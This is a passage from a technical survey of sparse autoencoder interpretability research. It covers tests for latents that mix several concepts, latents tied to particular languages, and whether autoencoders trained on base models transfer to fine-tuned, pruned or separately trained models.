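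A latent can divide into meaningful parts without being entangled. An Einstein latent that fires only on Einstein responds to one concept, even though it writes several related facts into the residual stream. Those extra facts become a problem when someone steers with the latent or removes it and changes more than its label suggests.

### Sampling the whole activation range

A latent that mixes several concepts can appear to represent only one, because researchers usually label latents from their strongest activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a response to the paper by Templeton and colleagues, makes this criticism of the Golden Gate Bridge latent and estimates, by eye from a published graph, that under 10% of the latent's activations concern the bridge. A commenter replied that strong activations matter more, because removing them harms the model's predictions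 more than removing weak ones, and suggested weighting each activation by its strength. But the commenter agreed that weak activations matter too, since the model may use them in other computations.

How much this matters depends on how the latent is used. Someone steering with a latent at ten times its maximum strength can largely ignore its weak activations. But if a system were shut down whenever a "code error" latent fired, there would be many false alarms, and raising the threshold to avoid them would mean missing some real errors.

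Testing a label on randomly chosen text may not reveal that a latent mixes concepts. Zhang and Wang give the example of a latent that fires on Socrates and on Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 100 tokens has about a 1% chance of including either. On the other samples, a judge whose label mentions only Socrates will score perfectly by predicting that the latent never fires.

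One way to test a latent's label is to divide the latent's activations into low, medium and high groups. A judge model then sees one example from each group and ranks them by activation strength, using only the label. If the latent fires strongly on Socrates and moderately on Los Angeles, a label that mentions only Socrates gives no reason to rank Los Angeles above the low example. Random guessing gets the order right one time in six.

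They applied this test to over 28,000 latents sampled from more than 600 SAEs. They were most interested in dominant latents, which account for the largest share of the total activation. For the most dominant quarter, the judge got the order right 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap persisted when they compared latents that fired equally often. It was largest for BatchTopK and TopK SAEs, at 5–6 percentage points, but JumpReLU and Gated SAEs (an earlier design) showed no significant gap.

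This is weak evidence of hidden mixing. The difference is small, and a wrong order can also come from a poor label or from a concept whose strength is hard to judge. The researchers partly address this with 210 SAEs trained on artificial data, where they knew the concepts and didn't need a judge model. There, too, dominant latents were less likely to fire only within a single concept. The results suggest that the latents contributing most to a reconstruction mix concepts somewhat more than the others do, which an average over all latents would not show.

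### Varying each concept independently

A test set usually varies little besides the concept researchers have in mind. If they test a suspected violin latent only on passages about violins and other instruments, they won't discover that it also fires on tax law. If all the violin passages are also concert reviews, they can't tell whether the latent responds to violins or to reviews. A better test includes all four combinations of the two properties in equal numbers.

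In *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026) did something similar with five motion concepts: speed, horizontal velocity, vertical velocity, acceleration and direction. They simulated 4,000 paths of a moving ball and chose a mixture of them in which the five concepts were almost uncorrelated. Their test flags a latent for a concept if the latent's activation reliably rises or falls with that concept during a video.

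To check the test, the researchers built artificial activations with each concept planted in a known direction, perpendicular to the others, and added 150 other properties and some noise. They trained an SAE with 6,144 latents on these activations, and the test flagged eight of the latents. Each flagged latent had a cosine similarity of 0.57 to 0.76 with the closest planted direction, so that direction accounted for about a third to three-fifths of the latent's squared length. One latent had a similarity of 0.62 with the direction for vertical velocity and 0.48 with the direction for horizontal velocity.

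The test flagged another latent for all five concepts, which overstates how much the latent mixed them. Its similarity was 0.61 with horizontal velocity and 0.44 with direction, but only 0.03 with acceleration. One likely reason is that a latent's activation can't be negative. A latent that fires only when the ball moves to the right will tend to fire more strongly when the ball moves fast, so the test may flag it for speed even if it has no component along the speed direction.

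The SAE was also poor. It was trained on only 19,200 examples and explained about 51% of the variance. The motion concepts were present in every activation, whereas SAEs are designed for concepts that are usually absent. On average, about a quarter of a flagged latent's squared length lay outside all the planted directions, so noise explains part of the imperfect match. The experiment shows that latents can mix concepts even when the concepts have perpendicular directions and are almost uncorrelated. But the concepts were not independent, because the two velocities together determine both speed and direction. The experiment also provides little evidence about how often mixing happens in a well-trained SAE for a language model.

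The matches got worse when Li and colleagues made the planted motion directions overlap, giving each pair a cosine similarity of 0.5. After they trained a new SAE, the test flagged 20 latents, with best similarities of 0.28 to 0.55.

This approach works only for concepts that researchers think to include. Li and colleagues prove that no set of videos can make velocity uncorrelated with every other motion concept at once. A latent may therefore pass the check for every listed concept and still mix in an unlisted one.

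### Checking recall and intervening

A latent can have high precision despite absorption, because a latent for words starting with "s" may stay off for "short" and still be right whenever it fires. In the first-letter experiments, sparser SAEs tended to have latents with high precision and low recall, while SAEs with a high L0 had the reverse. Researchers who read only examples where a latent fires would therefore favour the sparser SAEs.

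The *Comments* post suggests measuring the Golden Gate Bridge latent's recall by searching a body of text for the bridge's full name and plotting the latent's activation on every occurrence. For concepts without a fixed name, a linear probe can find the examples. Researchers can then check which other latents fire on the examples that the probe classifies correctly but the original latent misses. *A is for Absorption* used this method to find latents that fire in place of a first-letter latent.

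Recall tests still don't reveal everything a latent writes. The "short" latent fires on the right word, so a label such as "the word short" would pass tests of both precision and recall. The latent's "starts with S" component shows up only in its decoder direction and in how the model's spelling changes when researchers remove the latent.

The effect of removing particular latents should be compared with the effect of removing others, because removing almost any latent can harm a model. Li and colleagues removed the directions of motion latents from three real video models and measured how well the models classified actions. In one model, accuracy fell from 68.1% to 57.8%, but removing an equal number of random latents lowered it to 56.2%. The fall to 57.8% therefore does not show that the motion latents were especially important for recognising actions.

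### Whether the model itself groups the concepts

Some mixed latents may be accurate. If the language model treats two concepts as one, a good SAE should do the same, and the latent looks mixed only because people separate the two. Bricken and colleagues give an example of a neuron that does better by firing for two of four concepts, which shows that a network can benefit from such grouping. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a unique set of smallest units exists, and recommend choosing the dictionary width that suits the task.

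The objection doesn't apply to the experiments on artificial data, where the researchers planted the features separately and the SAEs mixed them anyway. It also doesn't fit the "short" latent well. The part of that latent that affected spelling lay along the direction the probe had learned from many different S words. The model therefore seems to represent the first letter the same way across words, and it was the SAE that tied the letter to "short".

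It is still unclear whether the model itself groups the concepts in latents such as the one for Einstein, because the meta-SAE analysis used only decoder directions and labels, not the model's behaviour. Researchers could test this by removing one part of the latent at a time and asking the model different questions about Einstein. If removing the German part changed only answers about his nationality, and removing the science part changed only answers about his work, the model would be using the parts separately. If each removal affected all the answers to a similar degree, the grouping would more likely be the model's own.

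## Latents that respond in two languages

A latent can also mix a concept with a language. Suppose a latent fires on some English texts and some Spanish texts, and its strongest examples are all about fraud. It could be any of four things:

- A shared concept, which fires on texts about fraud in either language.
- A marker of one language, which fires on Spanish whatever the topic. The English texts that activate it may contain Spanish names or quotations.
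- A marker of foreign or mixed-language text, which fires on anything that isn't plain English.
- An accidental mixture of unrelated meanings, such as fraud in English and football in Spanish. This can arise for the same reasons as any other entangled latent, for example because the SAE is too narrow.

Only the shared concept deserves the label "fraud", but a badly chosen set of test texts can make the others look like one.

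### A false discovery and the four-cell test

Suppose a latent marks Spanish, firing on 95% of Spanish texts and 2% of English texts, whatever they are about. A researcher looking for a fraud latent tests it on 100 Spanish texts about fraud and 100 English texts about other things. It fires on 95 of the Spanish texts and 2 of the English ones. Since 95 of those 97 texts are about fraud, it looks like an excellent fraud latent, with 98% precision and 95% recall.

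The mistake becomes obvious with 100 texts for each combination of concept and language:

| | About fraud | Not about fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | fires on 95 | fires on 95 |
| English | fires on 2 | fires on 2 |

The latent now fires on 194 texts, and only 97 of them are about fraud, so its precision is 50%, the same as picking texts at random. There are 200 fraud texts in total, so its recall is 48.5%.

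This four-cell design is the minimum test of whether a latent represents a concept rather than a language. Researchers can fill the cells by translating each text, which keeps the topic the same across languages. They should also report how often the latent fires in each cell, because different patterns can produce the same pooled score. A latent that fires on 95% of English fraud texts and 2% of everything else would also have a recall of 48.5%, but it does detect fraud, though only in English.

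Some of the four possibilities need a further check:

| Type of latent | English, fraud | English, other | Spanish, fraud | Spanish, other | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared concept | Fires | Off | Fires | Off | Fires on fraud in a third language |
| Marker of Spanish | Off | Off | Fires | Fires | Off in French and Korean |
| Marker of foreign text | Off | Off | Fires | Fires | Fires in French and Korean |
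| Fraud in English, football in Spanish | Fires | Off | Off | Fires on football | Read examples in each language separately |

An accidental mixture is the easiest to miss, because the Spanish texts on other topics may not include any about football.

### Grammatical concepts shared across languages

The best evidence for shared concepts comes from grammar. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied two models with 8 billion parameters each. Llama 3 learned mostly from English text, while Aya-23 was built to support 23 languages. The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of each model, using 250 million tokens from the Pile, which is mostly English.

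For each language and each grammatical concept, such as number, gender or tense, the researchers trained a linear probe on the model's activations. They then estimated how much each latent contributed to the probe's output and kept the 32 that contributed most. For some concepts, the lists for different languages overlapped by up to 50%. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

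This procedure makes language markers an unlikely explanation. Each probe had to separate, for example, singular from plural within one language. A latent that fires equally on all Spanish text can't help make that distinction, so it should not appear on the list for Spanish.

The researchers also measured how well the probes worked after removing latents. When they removed every latent that appeared on the lists of at least two languages, average accuracy for Llama 3 fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those latents lowered it to 64%, so a fairly small set of widely shared latents carried most of the information the probes used.

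To test whether Llama 3 uses these latents, Brinkmann and colleagues had it translate sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while they held one latent at an artificial value. For example, they tried to change a translation from present to past tense. Changing one latent was often enough, and it rarely affected the other grammatical properties they checked. For some concepts, though, it often failed, and on more natural sentences the researchers had to adjust the strength of the intervention for each concept and language. They chose the latents by hand, and some interventions produced nonsense.

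A latent can respond to several languages and still mix two grammatical concepts. On average, two grammatical values shared about 14% of their multilingual latents, but masculine gender and singular number shared 41%. The researchers attribute this larger overlap to words that express both at once, such as the French pronoun "il".

### Latents for a single language

Other latents do mark particular languages. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) ranked latents by their average activation on one language minus their average activation on nine others, using translations of the same sentences. One latent at layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B had an average activation of 16.5 on Chinese and 0 on English, French and Spanish, but it also averaged 4.7 on Japanese and 2.5 on Korean. Its score is still about 15.4 because averaging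 over nine languages hides the weaker responses to Japanese and Korean.

Language latents also respond to context. Deng and colleagues placed nouns from several languages at the end of Spanish sentences. A French or Korean noun activated the Spanish latent more strongly there than it did alone, though less strongly than a Spanish noun did. The Spanish context also weakened the French latent's response to the French noun. A Spanish latent may therefore fire on a Korean word without representing anything about Korean, which is one reason to include mixed-language text in a test.

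When the researchers removed the top two latents for a language, the model became much worse at predicting text in that language but changed little on the others. French was a partial exception because, in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, its second-ranked latent was also one of the top two for Spanish, and removing it harmed predictions in both languages. That latent may represent something French and Spanish share, in which case "French" would be too narrow a label.

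*Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) chose latents by comparing Chinese, Japanese, Spanish and French each only with English, so a latent chosen for Spanish could instead respond to any non-English text. However, changing one latent at one layer shifted the model's output to the intended language with up to 90% success. A latent that responds to non-English text in general probably wouldn't select one language so reliably.

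Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, searched about two million latents across the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B for ones that respond selectively to any of 15 languages. They counted a latent only if it fired on more than 10% of the tokens and at least 98% of the examples in a language, and no other language reached half of its highest firing rate. They found 540 latents specific to one language, mostly in the middle and late layers, and 503 shared by two or more. Latents shared by at least nine languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers.

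The strongest examples for some of the 540 latents were puzzling. A Japanese latent responded strongly to parts of Bulgarian words, and a Turkish one to verb endings in Romance languages. These may be accidental mixtures or reflect a pattern in word structure that nobody has identified.

Automatic labels for other latents named a topic instead of the language. Two Korean latents had labels about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. But to meet the definition, each latent had to fire on at least 98% of the examples in its language, and very few of those examples can have been about King Sejong. The labels describe only the strongest activations. Someone searching the labels for a King Sejong latent would find one that mainly marks Korean, and a test comparing Korean texts about the king with English texts about other things would appear to confirm the label.

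Suppressing the latents for one language mostly harmed the model's predictions in that language. On a reasoning test, however, suppressing the Japanese latents in all layers reduced accuracy on English questions from 81% to 52%, where guessing would score about 50%. When the researchers suppressed them only in layers 3–13, English accuracy barely changed. The researchers subtracted a fixed amount of each latent's direction at every token, even where the latent was off. This could disrupt the model in other ways, so the drop does not prove that the model uses Japanese latents to answer English questions.

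### Fewer latents for the most common languages

Andrylie and colleagues used SAEs trained on text that was about 74% English, 8% German, 7% Spanish, 7% French and 4% Italian. They found that all five languages had fewer language-specific latents than the other ten, which include Korean, Thai and Bulgarian. The frequency rule suggests the opposite, that languages common in the training text should have more latents of their own.

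The definition may be part of the explanation. Andrylie and colleagues suggest that English latents are finer-grained and may not fire often enough to be counted. An SAE trained on plenty of English text can learn separate latents for conversation, legal prose and thousands of topics, none of which fires on 98% of English sentences. If it is trained on very little Thai, it may represent most Thai text with a few broad latents that fire on nearly every sentence. The count would then measure how broad a language's latents are rather than how many the SAE has for that language.

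Similarity between languages could also matter, because a latent that fires on both Spanish and Portuguese is not specific to either. But similarity can't be the whole explanation, because Portuguese is closely related to Spanish, French and Italian and still had more language-specific latents than any of them. Andrylie and colleagues propose training SAEs on equal amounts of text in each language, which would help settle the question. Researchers would also need to count the narrower latents that the current definition excludes.

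### Whether labels hold across languages and scripts

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested whether latents whose labels describe a meaning respond to the same meaning in other languages. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one into the other without losing anything. The script can therefore change while the language, wording and meaning stay the same.

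Karne used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, with a paraphrase of each. Native speakers checked the paraphrases. For each sentence, he recorded which latents in Gemma 3 27B's 16k-latent SAEs were active on the last token. He compared sentences by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of latents active on both divided by the number active on at least one.

When only the script changed, the average overlap across layers was 0.73. The overlap was 0.63 between a sentence and its paraphrase in English, and 0.50 between the same sentence in Serbian and Russian. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share only their meaning, and their overlap was 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. If each sentence activates 15 latents, an overlap of 0.39 means about eight latents in common, and 0.13 means three or four. Shared meaning therefore accounts for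 a good part of the overlap.

Next, Karne selected latents that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose automatic labels described the sentence's content. He measured how often these latents failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
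| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the latents missed the Serbian versions about four times as often as the English paraphrases and about twice as often as the Russian originals. They also missed Serbian in Cyrillic script 1.35 times as often as Serbian in Latin script (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). At layer 16, the two scripts did not clearly differ. One latent labelled "Olympic athletes" responded to three versions of a sentence about a Polish skier, but not to the Serbian Cyrillic one.

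The comparison between scripts is the most convincing part, because the two Serbian versions mean exactly the same thing and Karne used neither to select the latents. The comparison with English and Russian is less fair, because he chose latents that had already fired on those languages. He acknowledges that this makes the absolute gaps upper bounds.

A miss is also less serious than it sounds. Karne looked only at the last token, so the "Olympic athletes" latent may have fired earlier in the Cyrillic sentence. He also points out that a more general latent may have fired in its place. Most of the latents fired on most of the Serbian sentences. The results show that a label based on a latent's strongest examples can overstate how reliably the latent responds in less common languages, but they don't show that the label is wrong.

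Forms that are rarer on the web tend to have higher miss rates. English is far more common there than Russian, and Russian is far more common than Serbian. Karne did not vary the training text, so the cause could be in the language model or in the SAE, as with rare concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet.

A small exploratory test on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B suggested a more serious failure, in which a latent changes meaning between languages. The test used 200 harmful requests, each in a plain and a jailbreak version, machine-translated into Japanese, Dutch and Spanish. One latent predicted refusal in English, with a coefficient of +0.98 (p = 0.014). In Japanese its coefficient was −0.79, so it was associated with compliance.

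This is very weak evidence. The SAE had about 16,000 latents, and a 5% significance threshold would flag one in 20 of those unrelated to refusal, so chance could explain the dozens of "refusal latents" found in English. Chance matches would then fail in other languages, and the Japanese reversal was a striking case picked from many comparisons. Nobody checked the translations. The test also judged refusal from the first 30 tokens of each reply, and a commenter suggested that Japanese refusals might fill those tokens with polite opening phrases. The latent's location is unclear because the account of the test gives both layer 12 and the final layer. The test included no intervention that could show whether the latent affects refusal in either language.

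### Writing French and understanding it

A latent that passes the four-cell test as a marker of French may still have a narrower role than the label "French" suggests. In *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026), suppressing a single French latent stopped Gemma 3 from writing French. The model could still understand French, so that ability did not depend on the latent. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, also stayed intact.

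The latent is therefore better described as one the model needs to write French. Calling it "the French feature" wrongly suggests that removing it would remove the model's knowledge of French. The result doesn't prove that the latent plays no part in understanding French, because other latents might take over when it is removed. The grammatical latents that Brinkmann and colleagues found could be among them, since they respond to number or tense in many languages. Brinkmann and colleagues also noticed that some latents with a strong effect on a probe had much less effect on what the model wrote.

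In another experiment on language latents, Deng and colleagues measured how well the model predicts the next word of French text. That score would get worse if the model became less likely to produce French words, even if its comprehension were unchanged. To find out what a language latent does, researchers need separate tests of writing, comprehension and translation in each direction.

A latent may also respond to a language without controlling which language the model writes. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) studied this in Gemma 3 4B using translation prompts. They copied the activation at the last token of a prompt asking for an English translation into the same position in a prompt asking for another language. At around layer 16, this switched most outputs to English. They then tried to cause the same switch by removing latents associated with the original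 language, adding latents associated with English, or both. Copying whole activations produced English in 76–97% of outputs, but changing the latents left the share at its usual 0–5%. The 50 best latents accounted for only about half of the squared length of the direction that caused the switch.

For closely related languages, such as Swedish and Norwegian, 50 latents accounted for 91–95% of the direction separating the two at layers 24–25. Changing those latents didn't switch the output language, but even copying the whole activation switched only 6–7% of outputs, so no change at that token was likely to switch the language. The model may set the language at other tokens or over several layers.

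Qian and Scherrer caution that another SAE might represent the switch to English with a few latents. Their SAEs for Gemma reconstructed the activations with an error of only 4–10% of the activation's length. For Llama 3.1 8B the error was 45–74%, too large for them to run the same test. If they had failed to control that model's language through the SAE's latents, the reason could have been that the SAE left out the relevant information.

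## When a base model's autoencoder can rebuild a fine-tuned model's activations

Most people use fine-tuned models, but many public SAEs were trained on base models. Gemma Scope covers every layer of the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but only three layers of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Training the collection took Lieberum and colleagues more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, so repeating it for every fine-tuned model would be impractical. Researchers can reuse a base model's SAE instead if fine-tuning hasn't moved the activations too far.

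### Why an SAE depends on its model's coordinates

An SAE's encoder and decoder directions are fixed lists of numbers, which only make sense in the coordinates of the model that supplied the training activations. Those coordinates are arbitrary. Suppose a second model is a copy of the first with its residual stream rotated by *R* and its weights adjusted to match, so that its activations are

$$\mathbf{x}' = R\,\mathbf{x}$$

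The two models behave identically and represent the same concepts, but a concept with direction **v** in the first model has direction *R***v** in the second. The first model's SAE still has its latent along **v**.

Even a small rotation can make an SAE's reconstruction much worse. The three-latent SAE in the earlier worked example reconstructs **x** = (3, 0.5) perfectly. Rotating that activation by 10 degrees gives about (2.87, 1.01). The third latent's dot product rises from 2.2 to 2.53, just above its threshold of 2.5, so it fires alongside the other two. The reconstruction becomes (4.39, 3.04), with a squared error of about 6.4, compared with the activation's squared length of 9.25.

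A 90-degree rotation gives (−0.5, 3). Only the second latent fires, and the squared error is just 0.25. But that latent now responds to the first concept, so a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that latents have kept their meaning.

Changing an activation's length can also change which latents fire. Doubling the activation to (6, 1) doubles every dot product but leaves the thresholds the same, so the third latent fires again. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation, each latent's dot product shifts by a fixed amount on all text, which can leave some latents always on and others always off. An SAE therefore works on the fine-tuned model without modification only if fine-tuning barely changes the directions, lengths and average of the activations.

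When these conditions fail, the explained variance can become strongly negative, which usually means that latents are firing when they should be off and adding large vectors to the reconstruction.

### Base and chat versions of three models

In 2024, the team behind the Qwen refusal experiments tested transfer between the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the first-generation Gemma 2B. For each pair, they trained one SAE on the base model and one on the chat model, using residual stream activations from a middle layer on text from the Pile. They ran both SAEs on both models. The table shows the results on the chat models, excluding a few tokens whose activation vectors were unusually long.

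| Chat model | SAE trained on | L0 | Loss recovered | Increase in loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Base model | 126 | 98.9% | 0.10 | 60.9% |
| Mistral 7B | Chat model | 101 | 99.0% | 0.08 | 69.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Base model | 18 | 97.6% | 0.24 | 59.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Chat model | 27 | 95.8% | 0.43 | 76.1% |
| Gemma 2B | Base model | 219 | 25.3% | 6.99 | −1,499% |
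| Gemma 2B | Chat model | 60 | 99.4% | 0.06 | 79.1% |

The base SAEs for Mistral and Qwen transferred almost completely when measured by loss. Qwen's base SAE even raised the chat model's loss less than the chat model's own SAE did. But the base SAEs explained less of the variance than the chat SAEs, by 8 points for Mistral and 17 for Qwen. They therefore missed part of the chat models' activations, but that part matters little for predicting web text. The loss recovered figures, as usual, overstate how well the SAEs work, because the baseline replaces activations with zeros, which raises Mistral's loss from 1.70 to 10.37.

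For Gemma, transfer failed by every measure. The base SAE's L0 rose from 39 on the base model to 219 on the chat model, where its reconstruction error was roughly 16 times the variance. The chat SAE transferred even worse to the base model, where it activated nearly 7,000 of its 32,768 latents per token and its reconstructions raised the loss from 2.1 to 98.

The team attributes this to the difference between the weights of Gemma's base and chat versions, which is unusually large for a fine-tuned model. This is plausible, since larger weight changes tend to move activations further. But weight change is only an indirect measure of that movement, because a model's weights can change a lot while barely affecting the layer being studied. Three pairs of models are also too few to show how much change is too much for the base model's autoencoder to work.

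Because chat models mostly process conversations, the team also had Mistral's chat version respond to about 50 instructions. On those responses, the base SAE explained 49.7% of the variance with a loss increase of 0.33, and the chat SAE explained 54.4% with an increase of 0.30. Both SAEs were trained only on web text and did worse on these responses than on web text, but the gap between them did not grow.

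The results on the instructions themselves are harder to interpret. Replacing the Qwen chat model's activations with the base SAE's imperfect reconstructions lowered its loss on the instructions by 0.51. Instruction tuning doesn't train a model to predict the user's words, so loss on those words is a poor measure of whether a reconstruction preserves the model's abilities.

### Tokens with very large activations

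In each of these models, less than 0.25% of tokens have activations many times longer than the rest. These tokens are mostly the marker at the start of a text, along with some newlines and other tokens near the beginning. Each SAE failed to reconstruct the long activations of the model it wasn't trained on.

Including these tokens lowered the base SAE's explained variance from 60.9% to 32.2% on Mistral's chat model and from 59.2% to −160% on Qwen's. It also raised the average number of active latents from 126 to 170 for Mistral and from 18 to 46 for Qwen. For so few tokens to raise the average that much, each must have activated roughly 20,000 latents in the Mistral SAE and 17,000 in the Qwen SAE, about half of Qwen's dictionary.

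A very long activation scales up every dot product in the encoder, so the negative offsets that normally keep latents off become negligible. Latents then turn on whenever their dot product is positive, which is the case for about half of all directions with any given vector. An SAE can avoid this for its own model because the start marker produces the same activation every time, so training can fit that one vector closely. Fine-tuning can change that vector, and because it is so long, even a small percentage change is large in absolute terms.

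Leaving these tokens out is reasonable for someone who only wants to know which latents fire on ordinary words, but less reasonable for someone who replaces activations while the model runs, because later tokens draw on information from earlier ones and the errors spread. Qwen's loss rose by 0.70 with all tokens included, compared with 0.24 when these were left out. Gemma's failure has a different cause, since the table's figures already exclude its long activations.

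### Predicting whether an SAE will transfer

A follow-up study, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, compared the activations directly by giving the base and fine-tuned models the same text and measuring the cosine similarity between their activations at each token. It also tested public SAEs for Mistral 7B and the first-generation Gemma 2B on a version of Mistral fine-tuned for mathematics and a version of Gemma fine-tuned to write Python. Each arrow in the table runs from the SAE's result on the base model to its result on the fine-tuned model, again without the longest activations.

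| Fine-tuned model | Average cosine similarity | Increase in loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 0.96 | 0.15 → 0.16 | 0.68 → 0.58 |
| Gemma 2B, Python | 0.67 | 0.51 → 4.21 | 0.97 → −10.27 |

A cosine similarity of 0.96 means that about 7% of an activation's squared length lies outside the direction of its base-model counterpart. At 0.67, the share is about 55%. The shift in Gemma's activations also showed up in the SAE's dead latents, the ones that never fired, which fell from 48% on the base model to 0.1% on the Python model. In a sample of ordinary latents, the average correlation between a latent's activations on the base and fine-tuned models was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma.

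Training on Python code may not have caused the SAE to fail, because the Python model started from Gemma's chat version, which had already failed the earlier test. The researchers also used the SAEs' original training text rather than mathematics or code, so the results may not hold for the tasks these models were fine-tuned to do.

The link between similarity and transfer is only suggestive, as the researchers acknowledge, because it rests on two model pairs. Cosine similarity ignores changes in vector length, so it could miss one way that transfer fails. Someone who already has the SAE and the fine-tuned model's activations can compute the explained variance and the increase in loss directly. Predicting transfer from similarity is more useful for choosing among many fine-tuned models, and comparing weights doesn't require any text.

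### Later layers, chat responses and pruned models

Gemma 2 does not show the failure seen in Gemma. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 42 layers in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They compared these with base-model SAEs on 1,024 of the chat model's responses. The base SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than the chat SAEs did, but the gap in explained variance was larger, as it was for Mistral and Qwen.

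Lieberum and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. An SAE that lacked the new features would then explain less variance without raising the loss much. If they are right, a base SAE works worst on what is new in the chat model, which is often the reason for studying that model. Their chat SAEs may miss some of it too, because they trained them on ordinary documents wrapped in the chat format rather than on real conversations.

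Transfer can also depend on layer depth. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, tested it in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They trained SAEs with 16k latents on the base and instruction-tuned versions at layers 1, 5, 10, 14, 23 and 27. On the instruction-tuned model, the two sets of SAEs changed the loss by almost the same amount at every layer except layer 27, where the base SAE raised it much more, including on responses to instructions.

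Wang and colleagues conclude that the base model's deepest activations lack some directions that instruction tuning makes important. The tests on Mistral, Qwen and Gemma 2 9B didn't reach the final layers, so they could not have found this problem. Dream-7B is only one model, and an unusual one, so other models may not have the same problem. The loss that Wang and colleagues report is more reliable than their explained variance, because their formula for explained variance divides the error by the activations' average squared length without first subtracting the mean. Even a baseline that always predicts the mean can therefore score well above zero.

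SAEs can also work on a model that has been pruned, which means setting many of its weights to zero so that it takes less compute to run. Pruning here involves no further training. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half the weights in the attention and feedforward layers of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B and compared existing SAEs with new ones trained on the pruned models. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance in the pruned model's residual stream, and the new one explained 88.3%. The gap was larger for the outputs of the attention layer (80.2% against 85.9%) and the feedforward layer (63.1% against 75.0%).

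In the residual stream, the original SAE raised the pruned model's loss by 0.11 and the new one raised it by 0.17, so retraining didn't help by that measure. The comparison isn't fully fair, because the new SAEs were trained on the Pile and the originals on text like Gemma 1's training data. Gupte and colleagues also recommend pruning the SAE itself. But removing a quarter of its weights left the explained variance in the residual stream at 86.7%, so pruning made the SAE smaller but didn't improve its fit to the pruned model.

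### Separately trained models

Fine-tuned models keep roughly the same coordinates as the base model because they start from its weights. Models trained separately from random weights lack this shared starting point, so their coordinates need not match. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on small transformers that check bracket sequences and on nine versions of Pythia 70M. The models in each group had the same architecture and training task but were trained separately from different random seeds.

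An SAE trained on one bracket model had a negative explained variance on the others at every internal point that McCann tested. He then looked for the rotation that best lined up the two models' activations **x**ₜ and **x**′ₜ on a single batch of text, after subtracting each model's average:

$$R^{*} = \arg\min_{R^{\top}R = I}\ \sum_t \lVert R\,\mathbf{x}'_t - \mathbf{x}_t \rVert^2$$

After this rotation, the same SAE's explained variance was 0.976 to 0.990, within 0.025 of its score on its own model. In Pythia, explained variance without the rotation ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers and was negative from the middle layers onward. The rotation raised it to between 0.85 and 0.99.

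The rotations were as large as chance would predict. A standard measure of how far a rotation is from leaving everything in place is

$$\lVert R - I \rVert_F = \sqrt{2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)}$$

where *d* is the number of entries in an activation and tr(*R*) is the sum of the rotation matrix's diagonal. For a random rotation that sum is close to zero, so with 512 entries the distance should be about √1024 = 32. McCann measured an average of 31.99 for Pythia.

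Good reconstruction after a rotation is weaker evidence of shared concepts than it seems. In the bracket models, the SAE also reconstructed random noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, as long as the noise had the same average and covariance as the activations. Much of the recovery may therefore come from matching the overall shape of the activations. The rotation recovered individual latents less well. Afterward, the average correlation between a latent's activations on two Pythia models was only 0.25 to 0.44.

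Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. He trained a separate SAE on each Pythia model and found that their decoder directions matched without any rotation, with an average best cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 in the middle layers. He concludes that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated coordinates. But a random rotation of the activations should rotate the decoder directions too, and the best match among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions would usually have a cosine similarity of only about 0.2. SAEs that started from the same random directions and moved little during training would match this closely without having learned the same features.

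Coordinates can also drift within a single training run. McCann trained an SAE on one Pythia model's checkpoint at step 3,000 and applied it to the final checkpoint at step 143,000. Its explained variance was −0.86, but a rotation raised it to 0.73. That rotation was about half as far from the identity as a random one. The result comes from one pair of checkpoints at one layer, separated by almost the whole of training. Fine-tuning is usually much shorter. McCann suggests that base-model SAEs transfer to chat models because fine-tuning rotates the activations only slightly, but he didn't test any base and chat pairs.

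### Adapting an SAE to a new checkpoint

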